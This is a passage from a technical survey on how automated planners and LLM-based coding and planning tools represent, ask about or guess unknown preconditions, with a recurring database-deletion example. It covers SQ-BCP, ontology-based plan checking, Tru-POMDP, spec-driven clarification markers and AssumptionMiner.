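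A run-time variable works only if the question has an answer of the expected kind. If the user replies "neither", delete(target) has no database to delete, so the plan would need a separate branch for that reply.

### Inferring an answer from an action's effects

Sometimes an agent can't observe a fact directly but can test for it. Moore's example is using litmus paper to find out whether a solution is acidic. The agent has to know that it dipped the paper in the solution, what colour the paper turned, and how the colour depends on acidity. Someone who finds red litmus paper on a table, without knowing where it has been, learns nothing about the solution. Moore wanted a planner to work out from such knowledge which actions can serve as tests, so that designers wouldn't have to list them.

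The first version of PKS had only limited support for inferring an unknown property from an action's outcome. In one example, an agent drops a box that will break if and only if it is fragile, but the databases can't store that connection. The designer had to add rules to let the planner infer fragility from whether the box broke.

The 2004 version can make some of these inferences itself. In Petrick and Bacchus's example, an agent pours a liquid on a healthy lawn and then checks the lawn. The planner is told that the liquid will kill the lawn if the liquid is poisonous. A dead lawn must have been killed by the pouring, so the liquid is poisonous if the lawn is dead and not poisonous if it is alive. The planner can therefore establish in advance that these two actions will reveal whether the liquid is poisonous.

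A database agent could find out in a similar way whether the finance report reads from A. It could run the report while briefly blocking access to A. If the report worked before and fails now, it reads from A. This inference is valid only if the agent has a complete description of what its actions do and nothing else changes in the meantime. If an engineer breaks the report during the test, the agent will reach the wrong conclusion.

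### Keeping only true, false and unknown

A simpler representation than PKS keeps two sets, the facts the agent knows to be true and those it knows to be false. Every other fact is unknown. Tuan, Baral and Son write this as a pair ⟨T, F⟩ in *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information*. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the two sets contain at most 20 entries in total, while a full belief state can be far larger.

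A sensing action creates a separate pair of sets for each possible answer. For other actions, the planner records an effect if it knows that the effect's condition holds. If the condition might hold, any known fact that the effect could change becomes unknown. Suppose a clean-up command deletes A's backup if the backup is more than 30 days old, and the agent doesn't know its age. After the command, "A has a backup" changes from true to unknown.

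This approximation makes planning easier. Tu and colleagues show that a computer can then check a proposed plan in polynomial time, so the time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Finding a plan of limited size is then NP-complete. With full reasoning about possible worlds, finding one is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder, roughly because the planner must also establish that the plan works in every possible world.

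However, the approximation can miss conclusions that depend on considering each possibility separately. Suppose an action makes q true if p holds and also makes q true if p doesn't hold. For example, a "safeguard" command might protect A's existing backup from deletion, or make a protected backup if none exists. Here, p is "A has a backup" and q is "A has a protected backup":

| Before the command | After the command |
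|---|---|
| A has a backup (p) | A has a protected backup (q) |
| A has no backup (not p) | A has a protected backup (q) |

Full reasoning over both rows shows that q will be true. The approximation evaluates each effect separately. The first effect requires p to be known true and the second requires it to be known false, so the approximation applies neither and leaves q unknown. A planner that requires q before the deletion then rejects a plan that would have worked.

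The planner can get around this by querying the backup system first. Each branch then has a known value for p and leads to q. But the agent has to make a query whose answer doesn't affect the result. The designer could instead describe the command as always producing a protected backup.

Tu and colleagues prove that the approximation is sound. It can miss conclusions that full reasoning would reach, but it never treats a conclusion as known if full reasoning wouldn't support it. In their experiments, most of the benchmark problems their planner couldn't solve required it to reason from an initial statement of the form "either A or B is true".

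### What these planners need in advance

All of these methods depend on a designer who describes the environment before planning starts, including which facts the planner can represent. Carreno and colleagues extend the planning language PDDL so that the designer can list unknown facts, the possible results of sensing each one, and the action that observes it. These entries resemble the question, possible answers and source in an open-question record. But the planner can't plan to find out a fact that nobody has listed, such as whether the finance report reads from A.

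The designer also has to describe what every action changes and what the agent will know afterwards. Petrick and Bacchus acknowledge that it isn't clear how easy this is. If the description of a server restart omits that it erases temporary backups, the planner will keep treating those backups as available. A correct answer can also become outdated on a shared server, but Carreno and colleagues assume that a fact never becomes unknown again once the agent has learned it.

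Finally, the planner needs sensors that return correct answers. Bacchus, in *Representations to Support Planning, Sensing, and Execution under Incomplete Knowledge*, considers assuming this reasonable for commands such as "ls". The assumption is less reasonable for a user, who may misunderstand a question or never reply. Eiter and colleagues point out that a sensor may also be broken or unavailable, so some facts can stay unknown. If a backup query times out, the agent can't follow either branch of a plan that covers only "yes" and "no".

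A sensor may also report a slightly different fact from the one the plan depends on. The backup system might report that a backup file exists, while the precondition for deleting A is that someone can restore the database from that file. If the designer treats these as the same fact, the planner will approve the deletion even when the file is corrupt.

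## Language-model planners and preconditions of unknown status

The planners in the previous section rely on a designer to list every action and its preconditions in advance. A language model can write preconditions as it plans, so it can handle requests that no designer foresaw. But it may leave out a precondition, or treat one as true without evidence.

### How SQ-BCP handles an unknown precondition

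*Teaching LLMs to Ask* (Qu, 2026) describes SQ-BCP (Self-Querying Bidirectional Categorical Planning), in which a language model labels each precondition "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". The model proposes several actions at a time, describing each in ordinary language and listing its effects and labelled preconditions. A formula scores each action by how close it would bring the agent to the goal, and the program examines the highest-scoring action first.

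A labelled precondition is similar to an open-question record. It states what the agent needs to know, has a status and belongs to the step that depends on it. When the label is "unknown", the program follows a fixed order:

1. It looks for an extra step that would make the precondition true, up to a set number of attempts. Qu calls this bridging.
2. If no extra step works, it asks the user one question.
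3. If the answer doesn't settle the precondition, it discards the action.

Suppose a database agent using this method considers deleting database A. It doesn't know whether A has a backup, but it can add a step that makes one, so it doesn't need to ask. It also doesn't know whether the user meant A, and it has to ask about that because no action can change which database the user had in mind.

The process always ends, because an action with u unknown preconditions and a limit of t bridging attempts takes at most u × (t + 1) steps to resolve. However, bridging before asking isn't always sensible. If the agent doesn't know whether any job reads from A, it could make "no job reads from A" true by shutting down every job on the server.

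SQ-BCP builds plans forward from the current state and backward from the goal until they meet. It accepts a plan only if every precondition is resolved and the plan passes two further checks. The first uses exact rules to compare resources, required facts and time. The second checks that the plan's final state and the goal agree on the goal's constraints. It uses a pullback, a construction from category theory that pairs things that agree on something they share.

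### A toy car from a wooden table

Qu illustrates the method with a request to make a toy car from a wooden table. The agent has the table, a saw, a ruler and two hours. The model first proposes three actions:

| Action | Unknown preconditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a toy car kit | There is a budget; a shop is nearby | 0.85 |
| Cut the table legs into wheels | The legs are cylindrical; their diameter is suitable | 0.12 |
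| Use the table top as the car's body | The top comes off; its size is suitable | 0.11 |

The program starts with the kit and asks about the budget. The user says there is none and that the agent must use existing materials, so the program drops this action. It then asks about the legs and is told that they are rectangular, which rules out cutting them directly into wheels.

The program then tries bridging, although the stated order puts bridging before asking. The model suggests reshaping the legs on a lathe, but the user has only hand tools. It then suggests sanding and carving the legs into rough cylinders, and the program accepts this step. The table top is too large for a toy car, so the model adds a step to cut a smaller piece from it. The last step is to make axles from leftover wood and assemble the car. The plan takes 6,900 of the available 7,200 seconds.

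One label in this example is wrong, and another is unsupported. The legs are rectangular in the initial description, but "the legs are cylindrical" is labelled "unknown", which leads to an unnecessary question. More seriously, "sandpaper is available" is labelled "satisfied", although the agent's list of resources doesn't include sandpaper and the user has mentioned only "hand tools". The program asks only about preconditions labelled "unknown", so it never asks about the sandpaper. The plan therefore depends on an unchecked assumption, which the labels should prevent.

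The final checks also depend on what the model writes. The goal requires a car that is safe for children, and the model lists "safe for children" as an effect of assembling it. The checker finds this fact in the final state and approves the plan, although nobody has considered sharp edges or small parts. Qu proves that accepted plans are compatible with the goal, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model described the actions correctly.

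### What the test measured

Qu tested SQ-BCP on how-to instructions from the website WikiHow and recipes from the RecipeNLG dataset. The prompt randomly omitted some of each task's preconditions, such as a required tool or ingredient, and the planner had to discover them. An oracle, a program with the correct answers, played the user. It answered questions truthfully and suggested possible substitutes.

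The table shows the percentage of plans that used a missing or wrong resource, averaged over prompts that revealed one to four preconditions. All methods used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could ask the oracle questions. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason step by step before it answers, while Self-Ask tells it to write questions along the way.

| Method | WikiHow | RecipeNLG |
|---|---|---|
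| Chain-of-thought | 83.2 | 64.1 |
| ReAct | 76.9 | 59.9 |
| Self-Ask | 26.0 | 15.7 |
| SQ-BCP | 14.9 | 5.8 |

Asking questions seems to account for most of the improvement. Self-Ask's rates are 57 and 48 percentage points below those of chain-of-thought prompting, and SQ-BCP's are another 11 and 10 points lower. The other methods could get the same answers, but only if the model generated a question. In SQ-BCP, the program automatically sends a question whenever a precondition is still unknown after bridging.

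It's unclear which part of SQ-BCP produced the last 10 points or so. Compared with Self-Ask, it adds labels, bridging, a search over many plans and the final checks. Qu's breakdown has a row for chain-of-thought prompting with the verifier, but Qu reports no results for it, explaining that most plans would fail the verifier if nothing resolved their unknown preconditions first. The breakdown also has no version with the labels but without the verifier. SQ-BCP may also have asked more questions than Self-Ask. It asked about 13.5 per task in the hardest setting, and the paper gives no corresponding number for Self-Ask.

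The results also depend on how well the model writes and labels preconditions. With o4-mini, a smaller model, 28.6% of SQ-BCP's WikiHow plans used a missing or wrong resource, a higher rate than Self-Ask's with GPT-4o. With the three other models tested, SQ-BCP's rate was between 10.1% and 11.4%. Qu suggests that o4-mini more often omitted or mislabelled important preconditions.

SQ-BCP must resolve every unknown before it accepts a plan, whereas a contingent planner can leave some to be resolved during execution. If the user replies "I'm not sure", SQ-BCP discards the action, even if a wrong guess would do little harm. The oracle in the test always had the answer, so the results don't show how often vague replies from real users would make the planner discard useful actions.

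### A plan checker with open-world logic

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write plans for a household robot and a separate program to check them. The checker has an ontology, a set of formal definitions that a program can reason with. The ontology defines a microwave as unsafe if it is on and contains something made of metal, and it defines pots as made of metal.

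The checker simulates the plan and, after each step, works out what follows from the definitions and looks for hazards. In one example, the model plans to heat soup by putting a metal pot in a microwave. The hazard appears at the step that turns the microwave on. The checker reports the step, the rule and the facts that caused the problem, and the model changes the plan to use a glass bowl.

The ontology language makes the open-world assumption. Wu and colleagues give the example of a plan that needs a working stove when the robot doesn't know whether the stove works. Their checker is meant to return "unknown", ask the user, add the answer to its facts and check the plan again. A closed-world checker would treat the precondition as false and reject the plan.

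But the open-world rule alone doesn't lead to a question. Suppose the robot's description of the scene doesn't mention what a dish is made of. The checker can't conclude that the dish is metal, so it can't prove a hazard. If it approves every plan without a proven hazard, it will let the robot microwave the dish. A closed-world checker that looks for the same hazard would make the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues partly solve this with a rule that treats a running microwave as unsafe if it contains an object of "unknown material". The rule applies only if the robot's vision system records "unknown material" as a value, not if it leaves the material out. The paper's detailed checking procedure returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so it doesn't specify when a missing fact should lead to a question.

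The main test used 210 kitchen tasks, with Gemini 2.5 as the planner. The table gives the results in percent:

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 |
| Language model with the safety rules as text | 0.9 | 70.5 | 21.4 |
| Checker that rejects plans without explanation | 0.0 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
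| Checker that explains the hazard | 0.0 | 77.3 | 20.2 |

Explaining the hazard helped the model repair a plan when it might otherwise have given up. But these results provide little evidence about unknown facts, because the researchers corrected the checker's description of each scene by hand before the test.

They also tested three scenarios with deliberate faults in the description. They gave a plate two conflicting materials, set the contents of a spray bottle to "unknown", and removed the knife from a task that involved slicing a tomato. The system never proposed a hazardous plan. However, the spray bottle's contents were explicitly marked as unknown, and a missing knife makes the task impossible but not dangerous. None of the three scenarios omitted a dangerous property from the description.

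### Using only observed facts or filling the gaps

SQ-BCP and the open-world checker both try to resolve unknowns before the agent acts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* measures the effects of guessing instead. It compares conservative agents, which use only observed facts, with aggressive agents, which fill in every missing fact with a guess.

In the first of two simulated domains, Coin Collector, the agent must fetch a coin in a nine-room building. It knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent moves into a neighbouring room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent makes up a complete route and revises it when a move fails. In some runs, the aggressive agent also receives priors, which are statistics about the hidden facts, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases.

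The table shows the results when the language model writes the steps itself. Each cell gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the average number of calls to the model:

| Model | Conservative | Aggressive without priors | Aggressive with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 / 4.23 | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 / 4.43 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 |
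| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 / 4.45 | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 |

All of these agents solved at least 99% of the problems. With priors, the aggressive agents made just over 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without priors, they made 3% to 19% fewer calls and failed about three times per problem.

The conservative agents never received the priors, so the 40% saving reflects both better information and planning further ahead. An agent could use the priors only to choose which room to explore first, but the study didn't test this.

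The second domain is a version of the ALFWorld household tasks, in which the agent must move an object from one room to another. The rooms have realistic contents, so the model can use common sense about where things usually are. DeepSeek's aggressive agent made 33% fewer calls than its conservative one, and Qwen's made 38% fewer, again with more failed attempts. Gemini attempted only ten problems in this domain, and its aggressive agent needed slightly more calls.

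Results were less consistent when the models translated the household tasks into a formal language for a conventional planner. DeepSeek solved 75% of the problems with the aggressive approach and 63% with the conservative one, while Qwen solved 26% and 30%. The conservative agents also had more failed attempts here.

A failed attempt does little harm in these simulations. If the agent tries to walk through a wall, the simulator rejects the move and leaves the agent where it was. In a real system, however, a command to delete the wrong database would go through. The paper recommends conservative planning when failures are serious or irreversible, but notes that nobody has tested its recommendations in real settings.

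A wrong guess can also go unnoticed for a while. Each move in Coin Collector names a direction and the room the agent expects to reach, but the simulator uses only the direction. In 20% of planning rounds, an aggressive agent arrived in a different room from the one in its plan and continued. Almost all of these rounds later ended in a rejected action. Comparing the expected room with the actual one would have revealed the mistake immediately.

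The study also included a hybrid agent that starts by guessing and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. With priors, the DeepSeek version averaged 1.01 failed attempts and 2.71 calls in Coin Collector. It failed less often than the aggressive agent but made slightly more calls.

### Probable facts written as certain ones

The same study examined how aggressive agents use priors when they write the problem in PDDL. A PDDL file lists a connection between two rooms as either present or absent, so it can't express that the connection is 83% likely. When the models received priors, more of the unobserved connections in their files came from those priors, especially the highly probable ones. The paper concludes that models treat priors nearly as facts.

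This is partly due to the task. The models were prompted to infer missing information, and the file format had no way to mark an inference as uncertain. Stronger evidence is that Gemini sometimes wrote a probable connection into the file after observing that it didn't exist. With priors, its failures from contradicting known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem, although the other two models showed no such increase.

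In a control test, the problem description gave every connection, so the models did not need priors. No aggressive agent failed by contradicting the description when it had no priors, but with priors DeepSeek did so in 5 of 100 problems, Gemini in 6 and Qwen in 1.

Writing probable facts as certain ones also hides how uncertain a whole plan is. If a route depends on three independent connections that are each 83% likely to exist, the chance that all three exist is 0.83³, or about 57%. The planner receives them as three facts and returns a route with no warning. The researchers calculated the priors from the test problems, so the priors were exactly right on average, and the study doesn't measure how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

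### Keeping several hypotheses

An agent can act before it has resolved its unknowns without relying on a single guess. Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, describe a planner for a kitchen robot that receives vague requests, such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". The robot doesn't know which objects the user wants, where they should go or which closed cupboards they are in. A language model generates hypotheses in three stages:

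1. It suggests several sets of objects that the user might want, with a confidence score for each set.
2. It chooses a destination for each object in a set.
3. For each object that the robot can't see, it suggests several closed places where the object might be, again with confidence scores.

Together, these choices form a complete hypothesis about the kitchen and the user's goal. Its weight is the product of the confidence scores, rescaled so that the weights of all hypotheses add up to 1. If the model gives 0.7 to "the user wants cereal" and 0.4 to "the cereal is in the pantry cabinet", the combined hypothesis has a weight of 0.28 before rescaling.

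A separate program keeps the hypotheses up to date. If the robot opens the pantry cabinet and finds no cereal, the program removes every hypothesis that placed the cereal there. If the total weight of the remaining hypotheses falls below a threshold, such as 0.3, the language model generates new ones. If the remaining hypotheses have a total weight of 0.2, the new ones share the other 0.8. A search program then simulates actions under the hypotheses and chooses the action with the best expected result.

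Tang and colleagues tested the planner on 300 simulated tasks, using GPT-4.1. On tasks with at least three unknown objects, ReAct succeeded less than 20% of the time, or about 40% with more detailed prompts. Tru-POMDP had a higher success rate than every other method tested. Versions of the planner without some of its parts show what the hypotheses contributed:

- Keeping only the most likely hypothesis made the results substantially worse, because the planner couldn't recover when that hypothesis was wrong.
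- Asking the language model for all the hypotheses at once, without the three stages, was worse than keeping only one.
- Giving the hypotheses to the language model and letting it choose the action produced the lowest success rate of all.

The planner therefore needed good hypotheses and a reliable way to use them, not just several hypotheses. The test made it easy to eliminate wrong hypotheses, since the robot saw everything in an open cupboard without error and its actions always had the expected effects.

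Tru-POMDP keeps its unknowns during execution but doesn't list them as questions. Uncertainty about which objects the user wants appears only as disagreement between hypotheses. The robot can move, open things, pick things up and put them down, but it has no action for asking the user. It learns what the user wants partly from being told which arrangements were wrong. This works for rearranging objects in a kitchen, but a database agent that learned this way would have to delete a database to find out whether it was the right one.

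## Open items and assumptions in requirements and in generated code

Software engineers often have to describe a program before anyone has settled every detail. Suppose a team plans to have a language model write a tool that deletes old staging databases every month. Nobody has decided how old a database must be before the tool deletes it, or whether the tool should make a backup first. An agent can look up whether database A has a backup, but the answers to these questions don't exist until somebody decides them.

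### "To be determined" entries

Engineers usually mark such a gap "to be determined", or TBD. IEEE 830, a guide to writing software requirements that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers last revised in 1998, treats any specification containing a TBD as incomplete. It accepts that TBDs are sometimes necessary, but requires each one to come with an explanation. For the requirement "the tool deletes staging databases older than TBD days", the explanation might be:

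| What the entry needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Why nobody knows the answer yet | The legal team hasn't set a retention period for test data |
| What will close the entry | A written decision from the legal team |
| Who is responsible | The head of infrastructure |
| By when | Before the design review on 1 March |

An open-question record has a field for the source of an answer, but the TBD rule also requires a deadline and a person responsible for getting the answer. The deadline and the responsible person matter more for decisions than for facts. An agent can get a fact from a backup system by querying it, but a legal team may never discuss retention periods unless someone pursues the matter.

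The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 replaced IEEE 830 in 2011, and its current edition dates from 2018. Under the standard, a set of requirements is complete only if it contains no "to be defined", "to be specified" or "to be resolved" clauses. Teams may resolve these clauses over several rounds, and how long each may stay open depends on its risks and on what relies on it.

An engineer can make an incomplete specification pass this kind of completeness test by replacing "TBD days" with "90 days" without asking anybody. The guess then looks like every other requirement, so a team that counts TBDs to measure progress also needs to know how each one was closed.

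### Issues, positions and questions

A TBD entry has no place for the competing answers or the reasons behind them. Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed a fuller record in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). In their issue-based information system, or IBIS, an issue is a disputed question, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. The backup decision might look like this:

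- **Issue:** Should the tool make a backup before it deletes a database?
- **First position:** Yes, always. One argument for it is that the team could reverse a wrong deletion. An argument against it is the cost of storage.
- **Second position:** Only if the latest backup is more than a week old. This saves storage, but the tool then has to find out reliably when the last backup ran.

Kunz and Rittel distinguished factual issues, about what is the case, from deontic issues, about what should be the case. "Does the tool have permission to read the backup system?" is factual, and a test could answer it. "Should the tool make a backup?" is deontic, so evidence can support a position, but somebody still has to choose one. An agent that treats a deontic issue as factual may search for an answer that doesn't exist, or find an old opinion in a document and store it as a fact.

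Potts, Takahashi and Antón connected questions directly to requirements in *Inquiry-Based Requirements Analysis* (1994), using a meeting scheduler as their case. Their inquiry cycle has three parts, which a team repeats:

1. **Documentation.** The team writes down requirements and scenarios, such as "the tool deletes old staging databases".
2. **Discussion.** Someone attaches a question to a requirement, such as "What happens if a database is old but still in use?" Others add possible answers and the reasons for them.
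3. **Evolution.** The team commits to an answer, which may lead to a change request. The request changes the requirement to "the tool deletes staging databases that nobody has used for 90 days".

The new requirement raises its own questions, such as what counts as use, and the cycle repeats. Because the change request links back to the discussion, a later reader can see why the requirement mentions use and not age. Potts and colleagues also classified the questions. "What if" questions, like the one above, are about what happens when something goes wrong in a scenario. Others are about who performs an action, when it happens or what kinds of thing a term covers. Analysts can use these categories to look for unknowns that nobody has raised.

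### Partial models

IBIS and the inquiry cycle store questions as text, so people have to work out how the open decisions affect the design. *Partial Models* (Famelis, Salay and Chechik, 2012) describes a way for a program to work this out. A partial model is a single design in which some elements are optional, plus a logical formula for which combinations the team allows. It represents every complete design that satisfies the formula.

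In the deletion tool, the step that deletes a database is fixed. Let X mean that the design includes a backup step, and Z that it includes a command to restore a deleted database. The team hasn't decided on either, but a restore command without a backup would be useless, so the formula is Z → X ("if Z, then X"). This rules out one of the four combinations. The table checks three properties against the remaining designs:

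| Design | Every restore command has a backup to use | A user can undo a deletion with one command | The tool only reads from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup step, no restore command | True | False | False |
| Backup step only | True | False | False |
| Backup step and restore command | True | True | False |
| **Result for the partial model** | **True** | **Maybe** | **False** |

The program can check a property without listing the designs. It uses a logic solver to test whether the formula and the property can hold together, and whether the formula can hold while the property fails. If both are possible, the result is "maybe". If only the first is possible, the property is true of every design, and if only the second is possible, it is false of every design. Avoiding the list helps because the number of designs can grow as fast as the number of worlds in a belief state, although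 the solver can still take a long time on hard cases.

A result of "true" resembles a certain answer from a database with nulls, because it holds however the team fills the gaps. The team can rely on the first property before it has decided anything. "Maybe" means the property depends on an open decision, so a team that needs one-command undo can't leave Z open. Choosing Z also settles X, because the formula then requires a backup step. In experiments and a case study of open-source software, Famelis and colleagues compared this approach with other ways of handling uncertainty and concluded that it adds little overhead.

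The method still needs someone to mark which elements are optional and write the formula, and a wrong formula would exclude designs the team might have wanted.

### Clarification markers in coding tools

Tools that use language models to write code have brought back the TBD under another name. In spec-driven development, a person and a model write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the model writes the program. In September 2025, GitHub released Spec Kit, a popular set of templates for this process. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025), by one of the engineers behind Spec Kit, calls the kit an experiment and gives an example of an ambiguous request. A manager asks for "notification preferences" and means a switch for each channel. One engineer builds a single on/off switch, another expects the program to use the operating system's settings,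 and nobody notices the difference for weeks.

*Feature Specification*, the software project notex.nvim's copy of the template, requires the model to mark each unclear point in the user's description by writing "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: specific question]" in the specification. For the deletion tool, the model might write "[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: after how many days is a database old?]". According to the Lossless Group's comparison of such tools, the marker is mandatory wherever the model would otherwise guess. If a user asks for a login page, for example, the model shouldn't assume that people log in with an email address and password. A checklist also requires that no markers remain before planning starts.

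A marker holds the question and shows which requirement it affects. Its opening words are always the same, so a simple text search can find every open question and block the next step. This would be much harder with remarks like "this may need checking". But unlike a TBD entry under IEEE 830, the marker has no responsible person or deadline. A model can also clear a marker by inventing an answer, so the final checklist has the same weakness as the completeness test.

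Spec Kit has a separate command for resolving unclear points. The version listed as SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify* has the model ask up to five questions and write the answers into the specification. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* treats this command as a regular step before planning when the work is a production feature or otherwise has real ambiguity. For quick experiments, the guide offers a shorter path without it. The limit of five keeps the conversation short, but a specification with more than five open decisions needs a second round or some guesses.

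There is little evidence on whether the markers help. The closest studies measure specifications as a whole. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications, plans and tasks of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, seven of them taken from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, including completeness. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded code changes in the third of projects with the best scores, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. However, the top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so differences between the projects may explain much of the gap. Results for the density of bugs and security flaws were mixed, and Claudino and colleagues treat the associations as hypotheses for later work.

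Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active projects. Most participants found that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that runs with a specification used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that it couldn't prove the code was better.

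Some participants valued the drafting itself, because reading the model's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. If that is the main benefit, a marker may help by making a person think, even if the model never reads the answer. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this directly by comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one but withhold it, and developers who write none. The interviews also suggest that people may miss markers, since most people who used these tools read specifications only in part or left the review to other agents.

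Researchers could study the markers with existing data. Agarwal and colleagues have published a collection of more than 470,000 specification files, which records signs of unfinished work such as unfilled placeholders. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by counting a specification's unresolved slots, clarification questions and mutually exclusive interpretations. It warns that counting questions isn't enough, because some models ask more readily than others. A specification could likewise have no markers because it is clear or because the model that wrote it rarely marks gaps.

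### Assumptions in finished code

If a model leaves no markers, someone can still look for its guesses in the code. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, presents a system that does this. Wu defines an implicit assumption as a statement that meets three conditions:

1. The user's request doesn't state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code.

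One of Wu's examples is a request for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A model's seven-line answer makes four choices that the request left open: it returns the numbers' positions rather than the numbers themselves, stops at the first matching pair, returns an empty list if there is no match, and uses extra memory to run faster.

The last choice, which concerns performance, fits Wu's definition only if speed and memory count as behaviour. Wu counts code as meaningfully different if it behaves differently on at least one permitted input, but a slower method can return the same results. Performance choices make up 22% of the assumptions in Wu's test set.

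For each assumption, the system stores an identifier, a category, a description, a reason for the choice, a list of alternatives, the lines of code involved, a confidence score and a severity rating. The six categories are input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security. The reason is the model's own account, which it writes when it examines the code. Wu notes that it is still an open question why a model makes a particular assumption.

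To connect a record to the code, the system first searches for words from the description and the alternatives, but only in the kinds of statement that suit the category. It then uses the program's structure to narrow the match. Wu counted a link as correct if the predicted and true regions shared at least half of all the lines they covered together. On 109 assumptions that people had checked, 56.9% of the system's links were correct, compared with 60.6% for plain keyword matching. When a language model chose the lines, 64.2% were correct.

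A developer can then confirm or change an assumption, and the system rewrites only the linked code. For example, if a login program protects stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method, the developer can choose the safer bcrypt. The system then sends the model the old and new assumptions, the linked code, and five lines on either side of it. In a test that changed one assumption in each of 180 programs, this method altered less of the code than the alternatives. The average edit distance (single-character edits divided by the length of the longer version) was 0.244, compared with 0.306 when a model edited the whole program and 0.549 when it wrote the function again.

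But only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, compared with 100% for the other methods. Most failures happened because assumptions depended on one another. For example, switching to bcrypt could break the code that handled a wrong password, which belonged to a separate record. AssumptionMiner links assumptions to code but doesn't check whether changing one assumption invalidates another, as the formula in a partial model would. Wu also didn't test whether the programs that compiled did what the revised assumption required.

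### What the extraction scores measure

Wu tested whether models could find the assumptions in 180 short programs. The reference list contains 676 assumptions, all first proposed by GPT-4o. Two developers checked the assumptions for 30 of the programs, removing two and correcting the categories of eight, but nobody checked the other 567.

The main measure is F1, which combines two others. Precision, P, is the share of the reported assumptions that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the reference assumptions that the system found. Then:

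F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The best result without GPT-4o came from combining two other models, which reached a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816. A method that read only the comments in the code scored 0.225.

The F1 of 0.816 is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that reads no code could match it. A reported assumption counts as correct if the reference list for that program has an unmatched assumption in the same category. A report that the function returns an empty list on failure would therefore match a reference assumption about a different error. Four categories also appear in most programs: input validation in 86%, error policy in 81%, performance in 76% and data format in 75%. A baseline that named these four for every program would make 720 reports, of which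 about 572 would count as correct. With 676 reference assumptions, its F1 would be 2 × 572 ÷ (720 + 676), or about 0.82.

Wu's stricter measure is therefore the one to use. It also requires the two descriptions to have similar meanings, according to a program that compares sentences. The combined models scored 0.66 on this measure. GPT-4o scored 0.81, but it had written the reference answers. The comparison program agreed with human judgments on only 24 of the 30 pairs used to set it up. All these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

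The system made two kinds of error that can mislead a reviewer. It sometimes missed assumptions that had no telltale words. For example, it missed that a program kept its users only in memory and would lose them when it stopped. It also sometimes reported assumptions that weren't in the code, such as login tokens expiring after an hour, so a developer who trusted the record would believe in a safeguard that didn't exist. Security and persistence, where mistakes can be most serious, account for only 13 of the 676 assumptions, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system detects them.

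### A recorded decision and an open one

An AssumptionMiner record describes a choice the model has already made. Wu presents the records as generated jointly with the code, but in the published procedure the model first writes the program and then examines it for unstated decisions. The record has no status field to distinguish a choice a developer has confirmed from one nobody has read.

Unlike asking first, this doesn't require the model to predict which questions will matter, because the code shows which choices it had to make. In an early comparison on 30 tasks, Wu had a model list the questions it would ask before coding. The questions matched the assumptions poorly, with an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for examining the code. The comparison favours examining the code, though, since a question can be worth asking even if the code happens to settle it correctly.

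Recording the choice afterwards works if someone reviews it before the program does any harm. If the deletion tool treats a database as old after 30 days, a developer can read the record and change the number, but an agent that writes the tool and runs it immediately will delete the databases before anyone can review that choice. A clarification marker or a partial model keeps the alternatives available until someone chooses, but that can delay the work. It makes sense to record routine choices that are easy to reverse and keep the others open.

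### Deciding before the model writes code

A third approach is to make people settle the details themselves. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each of 72 people one of two deliberately vague programming tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting, to complete with ChatGPT-4o. One group started without a specification. Another began by filling in a short template with fields for inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third began with a longer template that had fields for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and how to choose between equally good results.

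The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program. On average, programs failed 21.5 tests without a specification, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one. The table gives the percentage of tests failed, by type:

| Type of test | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that must always hold | 92.7 | 85.4 | 31.5 |
| Missing constraints | 76.5 | 71.1 | 51.4 |
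| Unsupported assumptions | 58.3 | 49.5 | 23.6 |
| Edge cases | 48.2 | 47.9 | 31.0 |
| Choosing between equal results | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

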